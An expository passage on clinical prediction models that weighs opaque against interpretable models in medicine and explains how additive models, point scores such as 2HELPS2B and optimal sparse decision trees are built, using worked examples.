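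The danger is therefore clearest when doctors reserve a beneficial treatment for patients with a good predicted chance of survival, as they might with scarce ventilators in a pandemic. If everyone previously received the treatment and it helps patients with good and poor predicted survival alike, using the model will harm the group that loses the treatment, and the model will be self-fulfilling. When doctors treat the patients at highest risk of a bad outcome, a self-fulfilling model is less likely, because it would require the treatment to harm at least some patients.

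The asthma example does not fit this setting, because doctors already treated the two groups differently. If one patient in ten had asthma and doctors sent those patients home, the model's AUC would fall from 0.53 to 0.48. Monitoring might reveal the mistake, but only after more patients had died.

Checking calibration would expose the radiotherapy mistake, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, rather than the predicted 40%. But good calibration after deployment does not show that a model has helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it has not changed outcomes.

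This claim seems too strong when a treatment has drawbacks other than its effect on the predicted outcome. The goal of the pneumonia project was to send patients home without increasing their risk of death. If it had succeeded, the predictions could have stayed well calibrated while patients avoided unnecessary hospital stays.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging models by how they affect treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial that would measure these effects directly by giving only some doctors access to a model.

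### Causal questions and causal inputs

A model can estimate a treatment's effect even if some of its predictors do not cause the outcome. Suppose researchers run a large randomised trial of a statin and record whether each person has yellow fingers at the start. Among people with yellow fingers, 12% of those not given the drug and 9% of those given it have a heart attack. Because the drug was assigned at random, these figures estimate the risk for people with yellow fingers without and with the drug. The model can therefore use yellow fingers as a predictor even though they do not cause heart attacks.

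Without a trial, researchers need to adjust for confounders, but the finished model need not include them as predictors. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend choosing the confounders and the predictors separately. In the hypertension example, researchers need to know who has had hypertension to calculate the potential risks of 12.8% and 9.6%. A doctor can then use those estimates for a patient whose history of hypertension is unknown, as long as the patient comes from a similar population.

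However, predictors should describe the patient before the treatment decision. The pneumonia records contained the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and treatment might already have affected some of them. The causes-only rule does not exclude such predictors. For example, it would allow respiratory disease in a model meant to estimate the effect of smoking on death from covid-19, because respiratory disease can cause such deaths. But smoking can cause respiratory disease, so including it could hide some of the harm from smoking.

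## Are opaque models unacceptable in clinical care?

The pneumonia team rejected its neural network because it might have contained other unseen mistakes like the one about asthma. Some researchers would apply the same reasoning to all of medicine. Rudin wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) agree, and in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* they say that developers should treat interpretability as a basic requirement.

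Critics of opaque models make four claims: the models hide errors, doctors can't combine an opaque prediction with other facts about a patient, patients are entitled to reasons, and nobody can take responsibility for a model that nobody can check. Each claim has some merit. Together they justify choosing the interpretable model when two models work equally well, but they don't justify a general ban on opaque models. A more accurate opaque model may still be better for patients, and finding out requires a trial with doctors who use it.

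### Errors that nobody can see

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Deasy and colleagues built it using many variables from patient records, without first choosing among them. One strong predictor of imminent death was a visit from a priest. The model could make mistakes in a hospital where priests visit everyone, or where they rarely visit. Its predictions may also add little to what doctors already know, since staff often call a priest when they expect a patient to die.

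Models that read images can take similar shortcuts. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites a study of models that diagnosed covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many were very accurate on the original data but relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders.

Testing can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut without anyone reading the model, because its accuracy falls where the shortcut fails. However, the test has to include a hospital where that happens, and a poor result shows only that something is wrong. A person who can read the model may notice the shortcut itself before it harms anyone.

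That person still has to recognise the mistake. The pneumonia team noticed the pattern for asthma but overlooked the similar ones for chronic lung disease and chest pain.

Checking a model is harder still when medical knowledge gives no guidance. In *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, a paper on blood infections, Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues (2025) value logistic regression partly because a strange association, or the absence of an expected one, can alert doctors to biased data. But they also describe a neural network that distinguishes candidaemia, a fungal infection of the blood, from bacterial infections. The network uses past colonisation with the fungus and routine laboratory results such as platelet counts. Those laboratory results tell a doctor almost nothing about the cause of an infection.

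Among more than 12,000 infections, the network detected 70% of the candidaemia cases, and 16% of the patients it flagged had the disease. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, it performed about as well as older models that use known risk factors. If such methods improve, doctors may have to decide whether to use predictions that make no clinical sense to them. Even if they could see the calculation, they would not know whether an unfamiliar pattern was an error or a discovery.

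Rudin adds that complicated models make user errors more likely. Her example, COMPAS, is a commercial program with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. If staff enter 1% of inputs wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 5% for a score with five inputs. This supports using models with few inputs more than it supports using readable ones. A published formula with 130 inputs would have the same problem, and an opaque model that took its inputs directly from hospital records would avoid these typing errors.

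### What a post-hoc explanation leaves out

Developers could keep the opaque model and explain it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin's main objection is that the imitation must be wrong for some patients, since a perfect imitation could replace the original.

This shows that the explanation must be imperfect, but it could still be useful. A hospital could run both models on each patient and warn the doctor whenever they disagree. If they agree for 900 of 1,000 patients, the doctor would at least know to ignore the explanation for the other 100.

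The 900 are a harder problem, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's imagined rule based on race would match many predictions of a model that never uses race. She suggests calling such rules "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they describe a pattern in the model's output and may not show how the model calculated it.

An explanation can also be too vague to help. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. Grote says the maps show doctors where to look but not what to see. He also cites experiments in which maps from a trained network were often much the same as maps from an untrained one with random weights, so those maps can't have depended much on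 what the network had learned.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current methods can give doctors useful explanations for individual patients. But explanations have other uses, and *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor models. The covid-19 study did this when it used saliency maps, among other methods, to find shortcuts. An auditor can compare hundreds of maps and then test a suspicion by altering the images, whereas a doctor has little time and only one patient's map to examine.

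Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raise a different objection. If a second program explains an opaque model, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may also be opaque. They conclude that transparency can't establish trust by itself. But by "transparency" they mean an explanation added from outside, and an interpretable model needs no second program. Their argument supports Rudin's criticism of explanations but doesn't address her case for interpretable models. They reply to that case mainly by asking whether building interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. The answer depends on how much accuracy such models lose.

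### Facts the model does not have

Doctors often know things that are not in a patient's record. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of sepsis, and the patient's family then mentions that he takes steroids, which weaken the immune system. If steroids triple the odds of sepsis among otherwise similar patients, the doctor could raise the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a risk of 25%.

This would count the same information twice if the model had already captured the effect of the steroids through another variable, such as the patient's high blood sugar. The doctor can see whether blood sugar affects an interpretable model's prediction, but Rudin argues that with an opaque model it is very difficult to judge how far a new fact should raise or lower the estimated risk.

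She points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to consider it themselves, and many may not know this. But they could learn it from a list of the program's inputs, even if its calculation remained secret. A list is less helpful for a model that reads the whole patient record, because almost any new fact could have already affected something in the record.

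By reading an interpretable model, a doctor can notice possible double counting, but can't work out exactly how much to adjust the prediction. In the sepsis example, the tripling of the odds came from outside the model. If blood sugar already accounts for part of the steroids' effect, the correct multiplier is probably lower than three, and finding it requires data on patients whose steroid use is known.

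Grote is concerned with the related decision of when to overrule a model. If doctors don't know whether its predictors make medical sense, they have little basis for rejecting its recommendations, especially in rare diseases and borderline cases. He adds that junior doctors tend to defer to a model's output, and that opacity may keep them from becoming experts.

### Reasons for patients

Giacobbe and colleagues connect explanation with patients' autonomy. A patient deciding on a treatment may want to know why the doctor recommends it, and a high score from a computer is a poor answer. Critics also worry that a model might rank treatments by how long they extend life, when some patients would prefer to suffer less.

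Durán and Jongsma reply that the second problem comes from offering patients no choice, and that an interpretable model could cause it too. They want a system to list several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can discuss them. The doctor must be able to explain what each treatment involves, but need not explain how the algorithm ranked them.

Their example of a premature baby shows that the reasons for a decision lie partly outside the model. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The parents need to hear about this choice, and knowing every step of the algorithm's calculation would not settle it.

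Patients may still want to know why their risk is high, but a list of the model's most important predictors can mislead them. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation of kidney disease, insulin had the strongest association with the disease but no effect on it. A patient told that insulin had raised her score might stop taking it. If patients are owed reasons they can act on, those reasons must be causal, and an interpretable model does not guarantee causal reasons. Grote thinks explaining a model's output to patients would burden them with technical material. He would rather they learn how the model works in general from their doctor or a consent form.

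### Responsibility for mistakes

If an opaque model recommends the wrong treatment, the doctor who followed it can't explain the error. Some ethicists conclude that the doctor can't be responsible for it, and that perhaps nobody is. Durán and Jongsma disagree. Doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how one works. They need to understand a machine well enough to control it, and Durán and Jongsma think the same standard should apply to algorithms.

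They also cite an argument that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease without being able to say how. We usually accept the reasons she gives later, even though they may not be the ones that influenced her.

The comparison with scanners is less reassuring when something goes wrong. Engineers can take a faulty scanner apart and find the broken component, but even the developers of a large neural network may be unable to say which part of the calculation caused an error. Grote reports another reply, that faults in technical systems come from people's design choices, so someone has to be able to examine the design. That person could be a developer or an outside auditor. The argument therefore supports giving investigators access to the model, its training data and its past predictions, but it doesn't require every doctor to follow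 the calculation.

Bektaş and Gönen also ask for more than a readable model. For them, accountability includes tests on outside data, checks for unfairness and honest estimates of uncertainty. A hospital could demand all of these from an opaque model.

### Judging a model by its results

Medicine already uses treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin to relieve pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. For decades, surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it from women with breast cancer, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less extensive operations worked as well.

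In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew a lesson for AI from this history. According to Grote, London wants hospitals to judge models by the same standards as other medical interventions, preferably in randomised trials. A doctor could then use an opaque model for the task on which it had been shown to work. London also wants trials to measure benefits to patients, because a more accurate diagnosis does not always lead to better health.

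Durán and Jongsma defend a related position, computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors are justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They look for four kinds of evidence:

- The system's results agree with known solutions and with experimental data.
- The results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model.
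- Similar systems have a record of success or failure.
- Experts in the field have examined and endorsed the system.

They also say that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability. This seems to conflict with their statement elsewhere that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

Grote finds the position too vague to apply. Under Durán and Jongsma's formal definition, a reliable system is more likely to give trustworthy results next time than an unreliable one that has been lucky so far. The definition sets no minimum accuracy, so if the old system is right 55% of the time, a new one that is right 60% of the time might qualify. Hospitals would need to know how accurate a system must be, for which patients and after what tests.

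He also sees a difference between drugs and models. If a trial includes all the relevant kinds of patients, doctors often assume the drug will work about as well elsewhere. But a model can fail in another hospital in the same city, because its accuracy also depends on cameras, software and how staff record data. His example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was so poor. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

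This is the best answer Rudin's side has to the comparison with drugs, but interpretable models can fail in new hospitals too. In the earlier example of smoking and a test, the full model was a table of four risks that anyone could read, yet it predicted badly at the hospital with the cheaper test. The table's advantage is that staff could see beforehand that it relied on the test and ask whether theirs was the same, though they would still have to know that the cheaper test gave more false positives.

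A model can also be accurate on average but work badly for one group of patients. Suppose it is right for 882 of 900 typical patients but for only 68 of 100 patients with a rare lung disease. Its overall accuracy is 95%, although it is wrong for almost a third of the patients with the disease. Researchers can discover this by testing the model, without inspecting how it works, but only if they think to report results for that group separately and have enough patients in it.

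### Do people catch more errors when they see the reasoning?

Much of the case for interpretable models assumes that people who can see how a model reached an answer will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with post-hoc explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from deliberately biased models, one of which rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw chest X-ray heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

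Without any help from AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could have been due to chance. The experiment used written cases, so clinicians might behave differently with a real patient whom they could examine again. It also tested only one kind of explanation and provides no direct evidence about interpretable models.

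Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested interpretable models on members of the public rather than clinicians in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw how the formula worked and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a two-input formula were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing the formula made participants worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes about unusual apartments. Grote cites this as evidence that extra information can overload people even when the model is simple.

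The result poses a problem for Rudin's side because the formula participants saw was the model itself, so unfaithful explanations can't be to blame. Still, a doctor knows more about pneumonia than most people know about apartment prices, and may have months to study a score before using it. The participants also weren't asked to check the formula before anyone else relied on it, which is how Caruana and colleagues found the patterns in the pneumonia data.

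Another experiment measured how much explanations help doctors who already have a model's prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, then to 88.5% with the map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the map last, so even this small gain might have come from looking at the scans again.

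People often like explanations more than these results would justify. The same review describes a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated one type of heat map highly for clarity and trustworthiness. In a randomised experiment with 118 non-experts, people preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. They said they understood and trusted these more than two other kinds. Neither result shows that people made better decisions, and greater trust does harm when the model is wrong.

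Professional experience may not offer much protection from bad AI advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a study that gave correct and incorrect AI feedback to radiographers and students. The radiographers were slightly more accurate than the students, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants viewed the images on their own devices, which may have made everyone less accurate than they would be at work.

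These experiments are evidence against the idea that adding an explanation makes an opaque model safe. However, none of them compared doctors using an interpretable medical model with doctors using an equally accurate opaque one.

### A ban, a preference or a demand for trials

A general ban on opaque models would be justified only if interpretability were always worth more than any accuracy lost to it, which is hard to defend in medicine. An opaque model might reliably detect 20 more cancers per 1,000 patients with the disease in the hospital that used it. Refusing to use it would then leave those 20 people undiagnosed, and none of the four claims is a good reason for them to accept that.

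A more accurate model does not necessarily help more patients. Suppose an opaque model detects 900 of 1,000 cases, but doctors act on only 60% of its correct warnings because they don't trust the others, so they treat 540 patients. If an interpretable model detects only 800 cases but doctors act on 75% of its correct warnings, they treat 600. The result would reverse if doctors acted on 70% of the opaque model's correct warnings, so the choice depends on how often doctors act on each model's warnings, which researchers have to measure.

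This supports requiring trials of interpretable models as well as opaque ones. A useful trial would compare how doctors perform alone, with an opaque model, with the same model plus explanations, and with an interpretable model. It should include cases the models get wrong and hospitals that had no part in building the models.

Researchers have already tried parts of this design. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments with help from GPT-4, now an old language model. The experiment randomly assigned radiologists to see only a diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a check for blind trust in an insulin-dosing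 system. In ten cases, the system's developers gave doctors false explanations without telling them, made by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature.

When two models perform equally well, there is a good case for choosing the interpretable one. It gives doctors and auditors an extra way to find mistakes, even if they don't always use it well, and patients lose nothing in accuracy. *Role of artificial intelligence in ICU therapeutic decision-making for severe infections* (Giacobbe, Vena and Bassetti, 2025) recommends this whenever the two perform very similarly. The models should be compared in the hospitals that will use them, since a small lead on the original data may disappear elsewhere.

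Grote would rather have a model whose workings people understand reasonably well, and which is stable in different settings, than one that does very well under some conditions and fails badly under others. He acknowledges that this is partly a value judgement. He doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace the best neural networks for tasks such as reading scans, so he favours networks with some interpretable parts.

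Hospitals that preferred interpretable models would use opaque ones only where interpretable ones fell short. Rudin wrote that she had worked on many high-stakes problems in health care, criminal justice and finance, and had never come across one that needed a completely opaque model. If that is generally true, these hospitals would use almost no opaque models, even without a ban.

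## How are interpretable models for patient records built?

Developers mostly build three kinds of interpretable model for tables of patient data. An additive model gives the doctor a curve for each predictor, a point score gives a few whole numbers to add up, and a sparse decision tree gives a short series of yes-or-no questions. All three existed long before modern machine learning, but computers can now search for the best-fitting model that is still small or simple enough to read.

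### Additive models

Logistic regression gives age a single weight, so each extra year changes the log-odds of the outcome by the same amount. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, b₀ is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for one predictor and fⱼₖ is a joint term for a pair of predictors. The function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For a quantity such as days in hospital, g can leave the expected outcome unchanged.

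Statisticians introduced these models in the 1980s and usually fitted smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released in the software package *InterpretML*, builds the curves from thousands of small decision trees instead. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the procedure. The program fits a shallow tree using only the first predictor and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that predictor's curve. It then fits a tree to the remaining errors, or residuals, using only the second predictor. After the last predictor, it starts again with the first.

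An invented example with 100 patients shows why the program takes small steps. The outcome is the length of stay in hospital:

| Patients | Number | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no diabetes | 40 | 4 days |
| Under 65, diabetes | 10 | 6 days |
| 65 or over, no diabetes | 10 | 7 days |
| 65 or over, diabetes | 40 | 9 days |

The program starts with the average stay, 6.5 days. Older patients stay 4.2 days longer than younger ones, but part of this difference comes from diabetes, which is more common in older patients. The first tree assigns older patients 2.1 days more than the average and younger patients 2.1 days less. If the program uses a tenth of each tree's values, it moves the age curve by 0.21 days in each direction. It then uses the diabetes tree to move the diabetes curve by 0.18 days.

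After many rounds, the age curve settles at 1.5 days above and below the average, and the diabetes curve at 1 day above and below. Age therefore accounts for 3 days and diabetes for 2, which reproduces all four averages. If the program had fitted age completely before diabetes and then stopped, it would have attributed 4.2 days to age and only 1.3 to diabetes. With small steps, the order of the predictors hardly matters. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend steps of a hundredth and 5,000 rounds. They also train on many random samples of the patients and combine the results.

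Separate curves can't represent every pattern. If older patients with diabetes stayed 12 days instead of 9, diabetes would add 2 days for younger patients and 5 for older ones. No single diabetes curve could show both effects, but a pair term for age and diabetes could. The program looks for the pairs of predictors that most improve the fit, and a doctor can view each pair as a heat map with one predictor on each axis.

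### Reading and editing the curves

Because the trees split patients at thresholds, each curve is a series of flat steps, which the program can store as a lookup table. To predict a patient's risk, the program looks up one number for each term and adds them to a starting value. Suppose a model of death from pneumonia starts at −3.0, which corresponds to a risk of 5%. A patient's age adds 1.2, her fast breathing adds 0.9 and her normal blood sodium subtracts 0.1. The total is −1.0, which corresponds to a risk of 27%.

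On this scale, a rise of 0.7 doubles the odds. A clinician can check a curve for places where it contradicts medical knowledge, such as a sudden drop in risk at dangerously high values of a blood test. The drop might reflect prompt treatment, a recording error or a lack of patients with such values.

A developer can correct a curve by changing entries in its table. Suppose the entry for asthma is −0.7 because, as in the pneumonia study, patients with asthma received more intensive care. Changing the entry to zero doubles the predicted odds for every patient with asthma, so a predicted risk of 5% becomes nearly 10%. Predictions for everyone else stay the same.

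Testing the edited model is harder because patients with asthma survived more often in the hospital's records. The edited model will therefore be less accurate for them when developers test it on held-back patients, and a developer who relied on that test would undo the correction.

Experts can also change which terms a model contains. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training a full explainable boosting machine for the best accuracy, then letting experts remove or add terms until the model matches what they know. The final model may be less accurate. In medicine, experts might remove a pair term that no doctor could explain.

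### Point scores

Doctors have used point scores for decades. CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, gives 2 points for a previous stroke and 1 each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A panel of experts chose these predictors and points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, presented a method called RiskSLIM that chooses them from data by minimising

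(1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of predictors used)

Here n is the number of patients, and sᵢ is patient i's total, including a constant. The label yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it did not. The points must be whole numbers within a small range, such as −5 to 5.

The first part of the formula is the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes. If a patient has the outcome, the loss is 0.7 for a predicted risk of 50% and 3.0 for a predicted risk of 5%. Minimising this loss therefore tends to produce well-calibrated risks. C is the penalty for each predictor used. If C is 0.01, the program will include another predictor only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01.

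Suppose the method produces a score for death in hospital with 2 points each for confusion, low blood pressure and an age over 75, 1 point for fast breathing, and a constant of −5. The risk is then

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − points))

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.7% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

A confused 80-year-old has 4 points and a risk of 27%. If her blood pressure is also low, she has 6 points and a risk of 73%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

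Rounding the weights of a fitted logistic regression can remove predictors or distort the predicted risks. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half the predictors. Multiplying the weights by 3.45 before rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, but the totals are then more than three times too large. Unless developers correct the risk formula for this scaling, a patient with a 73% risk would get a prediction of about 97%.

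Ustun and Rudin found this problem when they compared scores with at most five predictors on data from 961 patients with breast lesions. A score made by multiplying and rounding had an AUC of 0.846, but its predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 16 percentage points. The RiskSLIM score had almost the same AUC, 0.843, with an average difference of only 5 points.

With 14 possible predictors and 11 possible values for each, as in the breast data, there are about 380 trillion possible scores. RiskSLIM finds the best one without checking each individually. It replaces the loss, which is shaped like a bowl, with flat surfaces that touch it from below. These are easier to minimise, and because they are never above the loss, no score can have a loss lower than their minimum. The program divides the possible scores into groups, calculates this lower limit for each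 group, and discards any group whose limit is worse than the best score found so far. When no remaining group could contain a better score, the best score found is proved optimal.

The program completed this proof for the breast data within 20 minutes. For a set of spam emails with 57 variables, it still had a gap of 28% between its best score and the limit. A completed proof helps developers because, if the best possible score performs badly, they know that their restrictions are too tight and that more searching won't help.

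Liu and colleagues gave up this proof to gain speed. Their program adds one predictor at a time while keeping the ten best partial models, then collects other sets of predictors that fit nearly as well. For each set, it tries 20 multipliers before rounding and adjusts the risk formula to match, which allows finer distinctions between patients. In one of their breast lesion scores, a point multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. The program finishes within minutes and offers doctors a choice of scores.

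### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

Critically ill patients can have seizures without visible signs. Hospitals detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* points out that long recordings are costly and uncomfortable, and can leave too little equipment for other patients. Doctors therefore want to know early which patients need a long recording.

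Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, applied RiskSLIM to 5,427 recordings from three hospitals. About one recording in eight contained a seizure. They limited the score to six predictors:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Periodic or rhythmic patterns on one side of the brain, or independent periodic patterns on both | 1 |
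| Any previous seizure | 1 |
| Occasional discharges of the kind seen in epilepsy | 1 |
| A repeating pattern with a frequency above 2 per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |

The published risks fit the formula 1 / (1 + exp(3 − points)). In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) tested the score on another 2,111 patients at six centres:

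| Points | Predicted risk | Had a seizure, original data | Had a seizure, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% or more | 84% | 93% |

The predictions stayed close to the observed frequencies even though seizures were more common in the new data, where 22% of patients had one. The AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 originally. This result is relevant to the causes-only rule because five of the six predictors are EEG patterns that are more plausibly signs of a disturbed brain than causes of its seizures. The test was not entirely independent, because one of the six centres had also supplied patients for the original data.

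The score also worked when doctors calculated it from only the first hour of EEG. For patients who had no seizure in that hour, Struck and colleagues recommend stopping then if the score is 0, recording for 12 hours if it is 1, and recording for at least 24 hours if it is 2 or more. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a hospital project that included the score in EEG reports to guide how long to monitor patients.

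Doctors later asked for an even simpler version with at most four predictors and strict rules about which ones it could combine. RiskSLIM took under 20 minutes to find the best score that met these conditions. The score's AUC was 0.801, so the doctors could see that the extra simplicity would lower the AUC by about 0.02.

### Optimal sparse trees

A decision tree divides patients by one question after another until each patient reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, look for the tree that minimises

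loss + λ × (number of leaves)

The loss can be the share of patients the tree misclassifies. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects the prediction for more than 1% of patients. For a rare disease, developers can instead use a loss based on balanced accuracy, so a tree can't do well by always predicting "no".

Most programs build trees greedily. They choose the best first question, then the best question within each branch, and never reconsider earlier choices. This can produce a poor tree when two predictors are useful only in combination. Suppose that transplant donors and recipients each have tissue type A or B, and that all four combinations are equally common. In this invented example, complications follow 90% of transplants between different types and 10% of those between matching types. Knowing only the donor's type, or only the recipient's, doesn't help predict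 the risk.

Suppose also that 60% of older recipients and 40% of younger ones have complications. A greedy program would split on age first, because no other single variable helps predict complications. That tree has two leaves and is wrong for 40% of patients, so with λ at 0.01 its total is 0.42. A tree that splits on the donor's type and then the recipient's has four leaves and is wrong for 10%, so its total is 0.14. If the greedy tree kept growing after its split on age, it would need eight leaves to be as accurate.

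An optimal search compares whole trees, but there are far too many to check individually, so it calculates a lower bound for each unfinished tree. Once the program has fixed some of a tree's leaves, splitting the other branches can't correct the mistakes in those leaves. For example, if the fixed leaves of a three-leaf tree are wrong for 12% of all patients, every tree that extends it has a total of at least 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The program has already found a tree with a total of 0.14, so it can discard these extensions without examining them.

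Other bounds limit how finely a tree can divide the patients. According to *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), an optimal tree never splits a group containing less than a share 2λ of the patients. With λ at 0.01 and 1,000 patients, it would never split a group of fewer than 20. Lin and colleagues also save computation by finding the best subtree for each group of patients only once, since different orders of questions can produce the same group. For example, asking about age and then diabetes gives the same group of older patients with diabetes as asking about diabetes first.

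Measurements such as blood pressure make the search for the best decision tree much slower, since every value in the data adds a possible threshold. Some programs skip any threshold between two patients with neighbouring values and the same outcome. Lin and colleagues proved that this shortcut can rule out the best tree. In a dataset they constructed to show this, it lowered the highest possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up the search differently, using guesses from a larger boosted model.

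The tree is "optimal" only for the training data and the chosen λ. Another tree may predict better for new patients, especially if the training data include few people with the outcome.

### What readers can get wrong

When two predictors are strongly correlated, the data may not show how much each contributes. In the example about hospital stays, suppose every older patient had diabetes and no younger patient did. The data would show only that the older group stayed 5 days longer. Boosting in small steps would divide the difference about equally, giving 2.5 days to age and 2.5 to diabetes, but giving all 5 to age would produce the same predictions for these patients. A doctor reading the diabetes curve would conclude that diabetes adds 2.5 days in the first case and none in the second.

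Point scores have a similar problem, since they often keep one correlated predictor and drop another. Liu and colleagues show two scores for breast lesions, built from the same data, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test patients. One subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the other ignores oval shapes and gives an extra point for an age of 45 or over. A doctor who saw only the second score might wrongly conclude that an oval shape was uninformative. Comparing several good scores makes this mistake less likely.

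A model can also have too many terms to read. The pneumonia records had 46 predictors, which form 1,035 possible pairs. If age appears in ten of these pairs, a doctor would have to combine its own curve with ten heat maps to find its full effect, even if each heat map is clear. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that explainable boosting machines can include interactions among three or more predictors, but that the usual overview of the model does not display them. Developers who want a readable model therefore have to limit the number of terms as well as their form.

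Even a short, stable model describes only associations. In the 2HELPS2B score, brief rhythmic discharges add 2 points, which multiplies the predicted odds of a seizure by about seven. A drug that suppressed the discharges might not divide the odds by seven, because the discharges and the seizures may both result from the same injury.

A model's agreement with medical knowledge is weaker evidence if its developers required that agreement. The developers of 2HELPS2B did not allow the program to give a known risk factor negative points. This rule sensibly protects against chance patterns in the data, but it also means the score could not have shown a previous seizure as protective, even if the records had contained a pattern like the one for asthma.

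## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up on patient records?

In the fairest comparisons on tables of patient data, well-built interpretable models have given up little or no accuracy. No theory guarantees this result for a new dataset, and there is little evidence yet on how interpretable models compare with the newest opaque ones.

### Many good models

Suppose developers search every model they could possibly build for the one that best fits their training data. If they then search only the readable models, the best fit they find may be equally good, but it cannot be better:

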